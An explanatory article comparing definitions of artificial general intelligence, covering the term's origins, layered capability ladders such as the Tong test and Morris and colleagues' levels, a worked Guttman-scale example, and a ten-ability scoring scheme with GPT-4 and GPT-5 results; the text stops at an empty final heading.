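# Defining artificial general intelligence: layered capabilities, milestones and behaviour

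## What is meant by artificial general intelligence?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI with the breadth and competence of human thought. In September 2026 Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, told reporters that he believed his company had reached it, but left users to decide whether its new model, GPT-6 Astra, met the definition, as Fried reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Users have many definitions to choose from. Two weeks later, Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI met some of the older definitions several years ago but still lacks faculties that others require. A similar disagreement arose in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of AGI in an early large language model. According to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), people largely agreed about what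 that model did but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of "artificial general intelligence" is in *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997), a paper written for the Fifth Foresight Conference on Molecular Nanotechnology. Gubrud applied the phrase to systems that match or exceed the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and can fill almost any industrial or military role that would otherwise need a human mind. These systems might or might not resemble the brain, and they did not have to be "conscious". Gubrud was worried about arms races. People tire, make mistakes and sometimes resist being sent to fight, which limits how fast a country can arm. Machines that could run a mine, fly an aircraft or plan a battle would remove that limit.

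Shane Legg, later a founder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same term a few years afterwards without knowing of Gubrud's paper. The AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book with the working title "Real AI". Goertzel thought this too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, as he recalled in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013), an interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He emailed friends for something better, and Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, dates the suggestion to 2001, while Goertzel remembers it as "2002 or so" in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*.

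The preface to *Artificial General Intelligence* (Goertzel and Pennachin, 2007) defines an AGI, "loosely speaking", as a system that has a reasonable degree of self-understanding and control over itself, can solve complex problems in a variety of settings, and can learn to solve problems that it did not know about when it was built. It contrasts this with "narrow AI", meaning programs for one job such as playing chess or diagnosing disease. The definition deliberately does not use humans as a standard. Some workshops of the time used the label "Human-Level Intelligence", which the editors disliked because human ability is so uneven across tasks that it is hard to say what the human level would be for a machine designed differently.

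Legg's definition did measure machines against people. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) gives it as a machine that can do the cognitive tasks that people can typically do. Within about ten years, "artificial general intelligence" had been used to mean a machine that could replace people at work, one that could learn what nobody had prepared it for, and one that could match the range of a human mind. A machine that meets one of these definitions may turn out to meet the others, but the definitions don't guarantee it.

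### How well, and at how many things

Musser argues that level of intelligence and generality are separate dimensions. Musser's examples are a pocket calculator, which is better at arithmetic than anyone alive but can do nothing else, and the first large language models, which could barely write a sensible paragraph but could be asked about almost anything. Recent talk of AGI, Musser adds, has tended to treat the two dimensions as one, so that "general" comes to mean "superhuman".

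Morris and colleagues define performance and generality more exactly. Performance is how well a system does a given task compared with people. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a target level of performance, so it can't be stated without first choosing that target. If a system does better than a fraction *p*ᵢ of the human comparison group on task *i*, its generality at threshold *t* is the set of tasks for which *p*ᵢ ≥ *t*. Raising *t* can remove tasks from this set but never add any, so the two dimensions are less independent than they seem in the calculator example.

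Much of the early disagreement about language models was about that threshold. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford argued in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do many things they hadn't been directly trained to do. Morris and colleagues agreed that generality mattered but also required some level of performance, which a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably does not yet meet on those tasks. They judged the chatbots of September 2023 "Competent" at short essays and simple coding and only "Emerging" (about equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better) at most other tasks. Those chatbots were therefore very general if the threshold was low, but not if it was set at the median skilled adult.

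Breadth also comes in degrees, but the scheme of Morris and colleagues has just two columns for it, "narrow" and "general". According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Kasirzadeh and Gabriel made this criticism in 2025 and proposed five levels of generality instead, the highest being a system that can do the entire suite of human cognitive tasks. People are not general without qualification either, so "as general as a human" is an uneven standard. In *Contemporary Approaches to Artificial General Intelligence*, the introduction to their 2007 book, Pennachin and Goertzel note that most people estimate probabilities badly in the abstract and much better when the same problem comes in a familiar social setting. On their account, human intelligence is strongest at what evolution prepared it for and handles much of the rest slowly, with aids like mathematics.

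### Which humans, and which machine

Definitions of AGI also differ in which people they compare systems with. Legg has more recently required a system to beat "typical human performance" on nearly every mental task an ordinary person can do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus calls this a subtle redefinition that moves the goalposts. Burnell and colleagues prefer a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, arguing that many of the abilities that matter in real life only develop fully in adulthood and through schooling. Hendrycks and colleagues' 2025 definition, summarised in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), compares systems with a "well-educated adult". Morris and colleagues count only adults who have the skill in question, so a system's English prose is compared with that of people who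 are literate and fluent in English. They reserve their top level, superintelligence, for systems that outperform all humans.

The choice of comparison group matters most for rare skills. Most adults cannot program, so any system that writes a simple working program outperforms the median adult, but it might do much worse than the median programmer. For skills that nearly everyone has, such as following a conversation, the two groups are almost the same, so the choice hardly matters. Legg addresses the problem differently, by limiting the tasks as well as the people. If typical humans cannot do research mathematics, a system's skill at it does not affect whether the system counts as AGI.

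Most people would also fall short of a definition that requires median performance on every ability at once. Burnell and colleagues score systems on ten faculties. If those faculties were statistically independent in people, only one person in 1,024 (two to the tenth power) would be above the median on all ten. The true share is larger, because people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but it must be well under half. A machine that is "average" at everything would have a more even set of abilities than most of the people it is meant to resemble.

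*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) concludes that "human-level" has no fixed reference point, because humans differ in education, culture and access to tools, and so cannot be used in a theoretical definition. That seems too strong for practical purposes, since a researcher can name a sample of people, test them and report the result. But if the researcher doesn't name the sample, others can't know what "human-level" meant.

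A definition of artificial general intelligence also needs to specify what counts as the machine. A model is the trained network, but people use a system, which combines the model with a harness, the software that gives it memory, tools and instructions. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, partly because developers often do not disclose its parts and partly because nobody will deploy the bare model. They acknowledge that the intelligence testers attribute to a model then depends on its harness, as if a person became more intelligent when handed a calculator. Testing the whole system also makes it less clear what a test measures. If a system looks up historical events on the internet, a history quiz no longer tests its memory. At a minimum, they propose giving the human participants the same tools.

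### Abilities, milestones and behaviour

Even with the people and the machine settled, there are different things one might look for.

One approach is to break general intelligence into abilities and test for each. Such a layered definition can be a ladder of ordered levels, like the one Morris and colleagues propose, or a capability profile, a set of separate scores in no order, like the ten faculties of Burnell and colleagues. This approach is attractive because the scores show what is missing. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) makes the standard objection that a collection of narrow abilities is not obviously the same as general intelligence, and that the list is never complete.

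A capability milestone, by contrast, names an achievement and leaves open which abilities a system needs to reach it. OpenAI's charter sets an economic milestone, defining AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and Gubrud's idea of a replacement for human brains in factories and armies is similar. Other milestones are more concrete. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus has proposed five tasks, including understanding a film, cooking in an arbitrary kitchen and writing 10,000 lines of code without a bug. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested giving an AI $100,000 and seeing whether it could make $1,000,000 in a few months. Success at such tasks is easy to recognise, but it is less clear what it would prove. Morris and colleagues doubt that passing Marcus's five tasks would be enough for AGI, though failing some of them might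 rule it out.

A behavioural criterion concerns how a system acts in open-ended or unfamiliar situations, regardless of its scores on a list of abilities. The learning clause in Goertzel and Pennachin's definition is one example, because it concerns how a system handles problems its makers did not foresee. Marcus's demand for flexibility, resourcefulness and reliability is another. Such criteria cover what a system tends to do as well as what it can do. Burnell and colleagues call these tendencies propensities, and they include a system's willingness to take risks. Burnell and colleagues leave propensities out of their ten faculties but acknowledge that propensities will affect how safe and reliable a system is in use.

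All of these differ from a process criterion, which is a requirement about how a system produces its behaviour. The best-known examples are consciousness and understanding. The philosopher John Searle had understanding in mind when he wrote of "strong AI", and Goertzel and Pennachin avoided that label partly because he had already given it a meaning. Other process criteria are less metaphysical. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have to devour the entire internet, which is an objection to how language models acquire their abilities, not to the abilities themselves. Morris and colleagues exclude process criteria on principle, largely because there is no agreed method for detecting something like consciousness in a machine. They also read Gubrud's definition as partly about process, since it mentions the brain's complexity. That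 reading is understandable, but Gubrud's next sentence allows for systems that are not modelled on the brain, and Gubrud was plainly concerned with the work they could do.

People use the word "behavioural" in two senses. In the broad sense, a test is behavioural if it assesses only a system's outputs, not its inner workings. This includes Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a judge converses by text and tries to tell machine from human, as well as multiple-choice exams and nearly all current definitions of AGI, including the ability lists and the milestones. In the narrow sense, a test is behavioural only if it assesses conduct in unscripted situations, which excludes the exams. The broad sense distinguishes Turing's view from Searle's but does not help distinguish modern definitions from one another, so from here on "behavioural criterion" has only the narrow sense.

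### A system that forgets

A system could prove theorems as well as the best mathematicians and handle most other mental tasks as well as a skilled adult, yet retain nothing new overnight. It would keep all the general knowledge it started with, but if someone corrected it on Monday, it would apply the correction perfectly for the rest of the day and lose it by Tuesday. In Burnell and colleagues' terms, this is a failure of memory rather than learning, because the system acquires new information without trouble and then loses it.

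Morris and colleagues define their levels of AGI by performance on *most* cognitive tasks. A system that can't remember earlier days could therefore rank as a Competent AGI or higher if most of the test tasks fit into a single day, although it is debatable whether such a system can learn new skills, which they also require. A profile of ten faculties should reveal the problem, because a score below the human median on any one faculty counts as a significant weakness. But this depends on how the scores within each faculty are combined. Burnell and colleagues place both general knowledge and the recall of particular events under memory, and they mention simple aggregation as one way to combine the scores. A high score for general knowledge could then hide the system's inability to remember what happened the day before.

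Different milestones also give different verdicts on the system, which retains nothing from one day to the next. If the milestone is to prove a famous conjecture, the system passes, provided that it can finish in a day. It would probably fail Suleyman's test, since it is hard to run a business for months without remembering what one bought last week. The system does worst under a behavioural criterion, because in an unfamiliar job lasting a month, its colleagues would have to explain things again every day. A process criterion based on understanding might not count the forgetting as a failure, since a person with severe amnesia can still understand a proof.

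An engineer could then add a notebook. The harness has the system write down what it learned each evening and read the notes each morning. The model is unchanged, but the system may now get through the month. Whether the system has gained a memory or only notes to read depends on whether the notebook counts as part of it.

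## How do layered definitions of AGI work, and are the layers really in order?

If the levels of a definition are in order, a system that forgets everything overnight should also lack the abilities ranked above memory. *Levels of AI Agents* (Huang, 2024) puts memory on level 3 and emotion, character and teamwork on level 5. But a chatbot that has lost yesterday's conversation can still be tactful and divide a job with other chatbots. So either the chatbot has not really reached level 5, or the levels are not in order.

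Whether the layers in a definition of AGI are really in order depends on what separates them. Some proposals use a different kind of ability for each layer, for example placing perception below social skill. Others use the same abilities throughout and base the layers on how well a system performs.

### Layers that differ in kind

*Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) set out a widely copied sequence, though it was about language learning rather than AGI. It describes what a machine would have to experience to learn language, in five "World Scopes": a curated corpus of text, the internet, perception, embodiment (acting in a real or simulated world) and social life. The paper illustrates the steps with the question of whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A learner that knows only a corpus can tell little more than that these are things one can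 hold. One with access to the internet may also learn that oranges and baseballs roll, and one with perception may learn that they differ in how easily they squash. Only a learner that has handled them appreciates that an orange feels like a baseball but peels and can be eaten like a banana. The social scope concerns why people say things. Someone who sees "BULL" written on a fence infers that a dangerous animal is on the other side, because somebody had a reason to write it.

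Bisk and colleagues claim that the scopes are nested (WS2 ⊂ WS3 ⊂ WS4 ⊂ WS5) and give a test for each step. A learner is not at the perception scope if it could succeed without perceiving anything, not at the embodiment scope if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences, and not at the social scope if its goals don't require cooperating with a human.

Xi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Rise and Potential of Large Language Model Based Agents*, presented the scopes in this account of language learning as five levels leading from language processing to general AI, and Huang later repeated the description. This is a significant change from the original claim. Bisk and colleagues had argued that a language learner needs these kinds of experience, not that a system with all of them would be generally intelligent.

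Huang's own ladder ranks AI agents, systems that perceive their surroundings, make decisions and act, by their parts. Level 0 has tools, perception and action but no AI. Level 1 adds hand-written rules. Level 2 replaces the rules with a system that learns from examples or rewards, and adds reasoning and decision making. Level 3 replaces that system with a large language model, and adds memory and reflection. Level 4 adds autonomous learning and generalisation, and level 5 adds personality and collaboration with other agents. Levels 2 and 3 replace the core of the system, so Huang's description of each level as the previous one with additional modules is only partly true. The ladder also includes a process criterion, because a machine that remembered and reflected without using a language model would have no obvious place on it.

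Huang took the idea of levels from the six levels of driving automation published by SAE International, an engineering standards body. *Personal LLM Agents* (2024) did the same. Its levels describe how much of a task a digital assistant takes over from its user, and the paper draws on discussions with 25 experts from eight companies that make such products. At level 1 the assistant follows explicit steps. At level 2 it works out the steps of a fixed task, such as looking up the weather. At level 3 it plans how to carry out requests such as "Tell Alice about my schedule for tomorrow". At level 4 it uses the user's history to offer personalised help unprompted. At level 5 it represents the user in complex affairs, collaborates with other agents and improves itself.

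Other proposals sort abilities without putting them in order. *How Far Are We From AGI* (Feng, Jin and colleagues, 2024) divides AGI into internal abilities, interfaces and systems. The internal abilities are perception, reasoning, memory and metacognition, which means monitoring one's own thinking. The interfaces connect these abilities to the digital world (including software tools), the physical world, other AI agents and humans. The systems part covers model architecture, training, computing platforms and cost. Unlike the other two parts, it concerns what makes an AGI feasible to build and run, not what an AGI can do. The paper describes progress separately, in three levels called Embryonic, Superhuman and Ultimate AGI.

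Mustafa Suleyman, by then the head of Microsoft AI, gave a looser list in Madrona's *IA Summit 2024 Fireside Chat* (2024). IQ covered accuracy and following instructions, EQ covered emotional intelligence, and AQ, the "actions quotient", covered using tools and communicating with other AIs. He said memory was the missing piece that would connect them. Suleyman was predicting what AI products would be able to do, not defining AGI. He also said that generality was only one definition of intelligence, and that another, the ability to focus on the right thing at the right time, was closer to how humans operate.

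Quotients like these predate Suleyman's talk, and labels such as EQ have no fixed meaning. Cichocki and Kuleshov (2020), in *Future Trends for Human-AI Collaboration*, sort AI systems by physical, intellectual, emotional, social, creative and ethical intelligence. Their emotional quotient for machines mostly measures how well a system assesses and regulates its own performance, and they warn against confusing it with recognising human emotions. A chatbot that is warm but unable to detect its own errors would score well on Suleyman's EQ and badly on theirs.

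### The Tong test

*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) objects to counting tasks at all. ("Tong" is the pronunciation of the Chinese character for "general".) It argues that if *N* tasks are not enough to make a system general, neither are *N* + 1, and concludes that an AGI must be able to handle an unlimited number of tasks that nobody defined in advance. But the same reasoning would show that no number of grains makes a heap. It establishes that the boundary is vague, not that the number is irrelevant. A tester can observe only a finite number of tasks, so any claim about an unlimited number is an extrapolation.

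Peng and colleagues instead propose a simulated world with physical objects and other agents in it. A task is a pair (φ_initial, φ_target), where each φ is a set of states of the world that count as equivalent. For example, many arrangements of cups count as "the table is tidy". Some tasks concern physical states, such as the position of a cup, and others concern social states, such as where another agent believes the cup is. The examples are domestic, such as a crying baby, a hundred-dollar bill on the floor beside spilled coffee, or a small child asking for sharp scissors. The aim is to see whether a system works out for itself what needs doing.

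The test assesses a system on five features: handling unlimited tasks, generating its own tasks, having values aligned with human ones, understanding causes, and embodiment, which may be virtual. It has five levels of milestones, and its value system also has five levels, from survival needs up to the good of the group. The order of the values comes from psychological theories such as Maslow's hierarchy of needs, but it doesn't always fit even people, who sometimes go hungry so that their children can eat. It may be undesirable in a machine, since most people would prefer a household robot that cared about the group without first developing a strong interest in its own survival.

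*TongSIM* (2025) describes a simulation platform for tests ranging from basic perception and movement to complex tasks and social intelligence. *Co-Recursive Semantic Self-Extension* (2026) welcomes the Tong test's move away from fixed question-and-answer tests, but argues that its supposedly infinite tasks are sampled from a space of objects, states and actions that the designers chose, and that its result is still a static set of scores on predefined dimensions. The first criticism seems right, though it would apply to any simulator. The second is less damaging, because a static score can still summarise how a system behaved in a changing environment.

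### Do the proposals agree on personalisation, social skill and tool use?

Personalisation, social skill and tool use recur in these proposals and in unordered lists, such as the eleven abilities that *Towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) in the Internet of Things (IoT)* (Dou, Ye and colleagues, 2023) uses to characterise AGI. But none of the proposals defines AGI as a combination of the three. *Personal LLM Agents* comes closest to giving each a level, but its levels rank assistants.

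| Proposal | Personalisation | Social skill | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bisk and colleagues | The machine has persistent experiences of its own (scope 5) | Scope 5 | No separate scope |
| Huang | No separate level, but memory is on level 3 | Level 5 | Level 0 upwards |
| *Personal LLM Agents* | Level 4 | Level 5, with other agents | Levels 2 and 3 |
| Feng and colleagues | No separate heading, but memory is an internal ability | Interfaces to agents and humans | Interface to the digital world |
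| Peng and colleagues | Learning human preferences | Social tasks | Making a tool, as an example of a harder task |
| Suleyman, at Madrona | Memory | EQ | AQ |
| Dou and colleagues | An application, not an ability | Interaction and emotion | Part of "actuation" |

The agreement is weaker than the table suggests, especially on personalisation. In *Personal LLM Agents*, personalisation means serving one user well. For Bisk and colleagues, it means that the machine itself has lived through a particular series of events. Huang's "personality" is the agent's own character, which need not adapt to anybody. Peng and colleagues want systems to learn human preferences, but want the resulting actions to match society's values rather than those of particular individuals.

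### Layers that differ in degree

Morris and colleagues grade performance instead. Level 0 is no AI, and level 1 (Emerging) roughly matches an unskilled person. A Competent system reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an Expert one the 90th and an Exceptional one the 99th, while a Superhuman one outperforms everyone. Their 2023 table grades narrow and general systems separately. Among narrow systems, it rates the chess computer Deep Blue as Exceptional and the protein-structure program AlphaFold as Superhuman, but it rates no general system above Emerging.

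The levels in this kind of ladder are necessarily in order, because raising the threshold can only remove tasks from the set that a system passes. If a system must reach the threshold on, say, 80% of a fixed set of tasks, then every Expert AGI is also a Competent AGI. But we can't tell from the level which tasks a system can do, since two systems could each pass 80 tasks out of 100 and fail a different 20.

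Six principles underlie the scheme. A definition should be about capabilities, not processes. It should include both generality and performance. It should require cognitive and metacognitive tasks, such as learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but not physical ones. It should be based on what a system could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it, because deployment also depends on law and public attitudes. It should use test tasks that people value in real life, even if they are hard to score. And it should describe stages of progress towards AGI instead of a single endpoint. This last principle lets rival definitions share one scale. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's view that AGI had already arrived at the Emerging level, Legg's original definition at Competent and the economic definition in OpenAI's charter at Exceptional.

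They put autonomy on a separate scale with six levels: no AI, then AI as a tool, consultant, collaborator, expert and fully autonomous agent. Greater capability "unlocks" more autonomy, but people may decide not to use it. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) separates autonomy from capability more firmly. It defines autonomy by the user's role, from operating the agent to observing it, and describes one agent at all five of its levels with the same model, tools and request (a report on the economic impact of generative AI). The user's involvement changes from level to level, but the agent's ability doesn't have to.

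OpenAI's scale, which Bloomberg reported in July 2024, does not make this separation. Its five levels are chatbots, "reasoners" that solve problems as well as a person with a doctorate, agents that can act for a user over several days, "innovators" that help to invent things, and AI that can do the work of an organisation. OpenAI reportedly told its staff it was at the first level and close to the second. The levels mix different kinds of things. Conversation is a way of using a system, reasoning is an ability, acting for days is partly a matter of permission, and invention is an achievement.

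Kasirzadeh and Gabriel criticize Morris and colleagues on the grounds that generality, like performance, comes in grades. If it does, AI systems don't always fall into a single order. Suppose that one system is Competent at nearly everything and another is Expert at half as many things. The first is higher on generality and the second on performance, so neither is simply above the other. Ranking systems on two graded dimensions requires someone to decide how much breadth is worth how much depth.

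### What a ladder needs in order to define AGI

Reaching the top level of a layered definition can mean "this is AGI" only if each level implies the ones below it, the levels cover everything general intelligence needs, and someone has set the pass mark. Definitions whose levels differ in degree easily meet the first requirement, but they do no better than other layered definitions on completeness and pass marks.

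Completeness is hard to establish because the proposals disagree about what is essential. Peng and colleagues require values and causal understanding, neither of which has a level on Huang's ladder. They also require embodiment, as do Bisk and colleagues, but Morris and colleagues leave it out. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) criticises a 2023 framework for excluding physical tasks without explanation, and argues that preferring mental tasks to physical ones is a value judgement. This criticism is only partly fair to Morris and colleagues, who do give reasons, including that physical abilities seem to lag behind the rest. They also allow that a system may need a body to learn some cognitive tasks. But although a lag in robotics is a reason to expect AGI without a body to come first, it gives no reason to think that such a system would be fully general.

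Layered definitions of AGI often don't specify how many tasks a system must pass. Morris and colleagues define their levels by performance on "most" tasks, but when they discuss a benchmark, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably not 100%, and decline to give a figure. A system that reached the median on 70 tasks out of 100 would be a Competent AGI by the first description but probably not by the second. They also want testers to keep adding tasks, which guards against systems trained only for the test but means that the standard can change from year to year. Dou and colleagues set a much lower standard. They describe AGI for connected devices as having human-like capabilities and add, in brackets, that this means more than one of the eleven they list. Read literally, this definition would include a device that could perceive and remember.

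### Testing the order: an invented example

Whether higher layers imply lower ones is something that one can check. The sociologist Louis Guttman developed a method in the 1940s for questionnaires about attitudes. On a perfectly cumulative scale, anyone who agrees with a strong statement also agrees with all the weaker ones, so the number of statements a person accepts reveals exactly which ones they were. Guttman's coefficient of reproducibility measures how close real answers come to this:

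reproducibility = 1 − (errors ÷ total number of answers)

By convention, 0.90 or more is good enough. The errors are the answers that would have to change for every row to fit the scale.

The following systems and results are invented. The ladder has five layers, and a 1 means the system passed that layer. An order violation is a pair of layers where the system passes the higher layer but fails the lower one.

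| System | 1. Language | 2. Reasoning | 3. Tool use | 4. Personalisation | 5. Social skill | Order violations | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

A and B fit the ladder. C has social skill without personalisation, and changing either result would make its row fit. D has tool use without reasoning, and social skill without reasoning or personalisation. Its row needs two changes. That makes three errors in 20 results, so reproducibility is 1 − 3/20 = 0.85, just short of the conventional threshold.

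A score of 0.85 is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing the more common result in each column, without using the ladder, would get 15 of the 20 right, or 0.75. The designer can also raise the score without any change in the systems. If the designer swaps personalisation and social skill, C fits perfectly, B and D have one error each, and reproducibility rises to 0.90. If D had failed reasoning with 58 points against a pass mark of 60, lowering the mark to 55 would also give 0.90. Doing both would give 0.95. A designer who wants to test a ladder therefore has to fix the order and the pass marks before seeing the results.

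Four systems are far too few for a real test, and real AI systems are not independent of one another, since companies copy each other's methods. Even a perfect scale across many systems would not establish the dependence between layers that a definition needs. If every company happened to give its models tools before memory, the scale would be perfect, but it would reflect the companies' plans and not any dependence of memory on tools, and the next company could reverse the order.

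### Abilities that arrived out of order

Real systems have skipped layers. Xi and colleagues observed in 2023 that language models belong to the second World Scope, the internet, yet social phenomena emerge when several of them interact. They thought such agents might reach the fifth scope, social interaction, by cooperating and competing. Most of these agents had little or no perception or embodiment, which are the third and fourth scopes.

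Bisk and colleagues anticipated the objection, writing that a chatbot can explore the principles of the social world and still lack the social standing that the fifth scope requires. But their tests do not require a system to reach the scopes in order. A program that negotiates by text, and can only reach its goals by getting a person to agree, meets the stated condition for the social scope but fails the one for perception, since it succeeds without perceiving anything. Bisk and colleagues can reply that cooperation is necessary but not sufficient for the social scope, and that a learner must also pass the earlier tests. That reply is consistent, but it makes the order part of the definition rather than a finding about how abilities develop.

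The nesting is more convincing as a claim about information than about the order of learning. A person in a conversation sees, acts and reads as well as talks, so the social layer contains the others. But that doesn't mean a machine has to acquire the abilities in that order, or from those sources. Bisk and colleagues gave the example of a driver who picks a compact parking space because "it" looked big enough or small enough. "It" is the space in the first case and the car in the second. Models trained only on text still had trouble with such sentences, but later language models handled them routinely after training mostly on more text.

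Huang's ladder has a similar problem near the top. In October 2024 Suleyman thought that models already showed fluent and graceful emotional interaction, which is part of level 5, but that good memory, which is part of level 3, was perhaps 18 months away. Huang's account of personality helps explain how this could happen. A developer can give a language model a character in a few minutes by describing it in the prompt, whereas getting the model to learn autonomously (level 4) is a research problem.

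Personalisation also came earlier than its place on the ladder suggests. *Personal LLM Agents* places it above strategic planning, but Dou and colleagues list personalised recommendations among the ordinary uses of narrow AI. A system can learn which films somebody likes without being able to plan an evening. The level-4 assistant is supposed to do much more than recommend films, so the ladder should define level 4 as the combination of personalisation and planning.

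OpenAI's levels are not strictly in order either. AlphaFold helped scientists to make discoveries, which is roughly what "innovators" are meant to do, but it cannot hold a conversation. Autonomy came out of order even among general systems, which one could argue are the only systems the levels cover. In 2023 Morris and colleagues listed fully autonomous personal assistants as not yet unlocked and thought that they would probably need an Exceptional AGI or a superintelligence. By 2025 companies were selling agents that carried out long tasks with little supervision, although these were far below the 99th percentile of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks. *Defining AI Agents* quotes OpenAI's current definition of agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Morris and colleagues had in mind a more demanding kind of autonomy, which companies had not achieved when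 they began selling agents. It also requires the system to stay aligned without constant oversight and to recognise when to consult a human.

Some abilities do depend on others. A system cannot adapt to a user's past corrections unless it has stored them, and it cannot work out where someone believes a cup is without some way of representing where cups can be. But these dependences are between particular abilities, and they form a web with several starting points, whereas a ladder of layers allows only one order.

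### Can levels be useful without a strict order?

Most people who propose levels are not trying to prove that development must follow them in order. Bisk and colleagues call theirs a roadmap and a lens for auditing progress, and they wanted to persuade language researchers to work on perception, action and social interaction. For that purpose, it doesn't matter much if a few abilities appear early. SAE, whose levels inspired many of the others, cautioned that its levels imply no particular order of market introduction. Goertzel takes a similar view of the Tong test. In Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI*, he welcomes standard environments and tests for unfinished AGI systems, provided that people treat them as "useful tools to play with" and not as definitive measuring devices. He adds that general intelligence is not precisely defined in the way that temperature is.

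This is a good defence of levels as a research aid, but it means dropping the claim that they define AGI. A rough order is enough for a researcher choosing the next project, but not for a company that announces AGI because its system has reached the top level, since the announcement implies that the system has also reached the lower ones.

The order also matters for safety. Morris and colleagues want each level to come with a list of the risks it introduces, so that policymakers can prepare. For example, they expect job displacement to become a serious risk at the Expert level, and the most extreme risks to emerge at the Exceptional level and above. But they also point out that it could be dangerous for a system to acquire strong knowledge of chemical engineering before strong ethical reasoning. A system with excellent chemistry and poor ethics could have the same rating on their scale as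 one with the reverse, so a regulator would need the separate scores to tell them apart.

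## Can a set of ability scores define AGI?

A capability profile would give the regulator those separate scores. But somebody still has to choose the abilities, decide how to test them and set the scores required if the profile is to define AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt so far. It defines AGI as an AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and proficient as that of a "well-educated adult", and scores systems against this standard from 0% to 100%, where 100% means AGI.

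### Ten abilities, ten points each

The definition's list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. Over about a century, researchers gave people many different mental tests and used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding which results rise and fall together. If people with large vocabularies also tend to know a lot of history, for example, both may depend on a broader ability to acquire and keep knowledge. CHC theory has three tiers: general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning about new problems in the middle, and dozens of narrow abilities, such as repeating a short list, at the bottom. Most major intelligence tests now follow the theory, explicitly or implicitly. Kevin McGrew, who did much to develop the theory, co-wrote the definition.

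Hendrycks and colleagues adapt the broad abilities into ten and weight each at 10%. They chose equal weights to stay agnostic about which abilities matter most. Reasoning about new problems might deserve more weight because it strongly predicts people's results on other mental tests, but that correlation need not hold in AI systems. They leave out physical skills and don't try to predict which jobs a system could do.

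These are the scores they gave to two OpenAI models, in points out of ten for each ability:

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | From recognising letters to writing essays | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | From arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, understanding other minds, planning, adapting to new rules | 0 | 7 |
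| Working memory | Holding and manipulating text, sounds and images | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for days | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge quickly and without inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, producing and reasoning about images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, writing, calculating and reacting quickly | 3 | 3 |
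| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

More than half of GPT-5's points (29 of 57) come from the first three rows, which roughly cover what schools teach. Its scores are uneven, with full marks for mathematics and none for remembering anything from an earlier session.

### How testers award the points

The definition is a collection of task descriptions with examples and, for many tasks, a pass mark on an existing test, not a data set that a computer can run. Anyone can give a system the questions and grade its answers, but Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals.

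Some pass marks come from exams for people. A system earns both points for science if it gets the top grade in two of the Advanced Placement exams in physics, chemistry and biology, which American students take at the end of secondary school. For induction, the testers use Raven's Progressive Matrices, puzzles that involve finding the missing piece of a pattern. They keep two private sets, each in a visual and a verbal version. GPT-5 got half marks, which a system earns by scoring from the 50th percentile of people up to the 90th. A lower score earns nothing, and a score at or above the 90th percentile earns full marks.

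In the storage tests, a tester tells the system a phone number, a story or a procedure, then starts a new session. The tester asks about it after the equivalent of two days or a week of other experiences, with external tools switched off. Personalisation accounts for one of the ten storage points.

Many of the points are all-or-nothing. A system gets four of the ten points for retrieval only if it gives false answers to fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Both models got zero for this part, as would a model that gave false answers to 6% of them. In visual perception, a system gets two points for mastering one of five skills and four for mastering all five, so the second, third and fourth skills earn nothing. A zero can therefore mean that a system narrowly missed the threshold, and a system can improve a good deal without any change in its score.

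The standard is also higher than "well-educated adult" suggests. Full marks require competition-level algebra, multivariable calculus and a place in the top tenth of people at pattern puzzles. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that 100% represents a "highly proficient" person who has mastered all the areas, not just someone with a degree. They don't report how any adults score, but most graduates would probably fall short. A blind professor would lose at least 14 points, ten for visual processing and four for visual working memory, but nobody would conclude that the professor lacked general intelligence. So general intelligence can't require a score of 100%, though such a score may be enough to show it.

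### Scores since 2025

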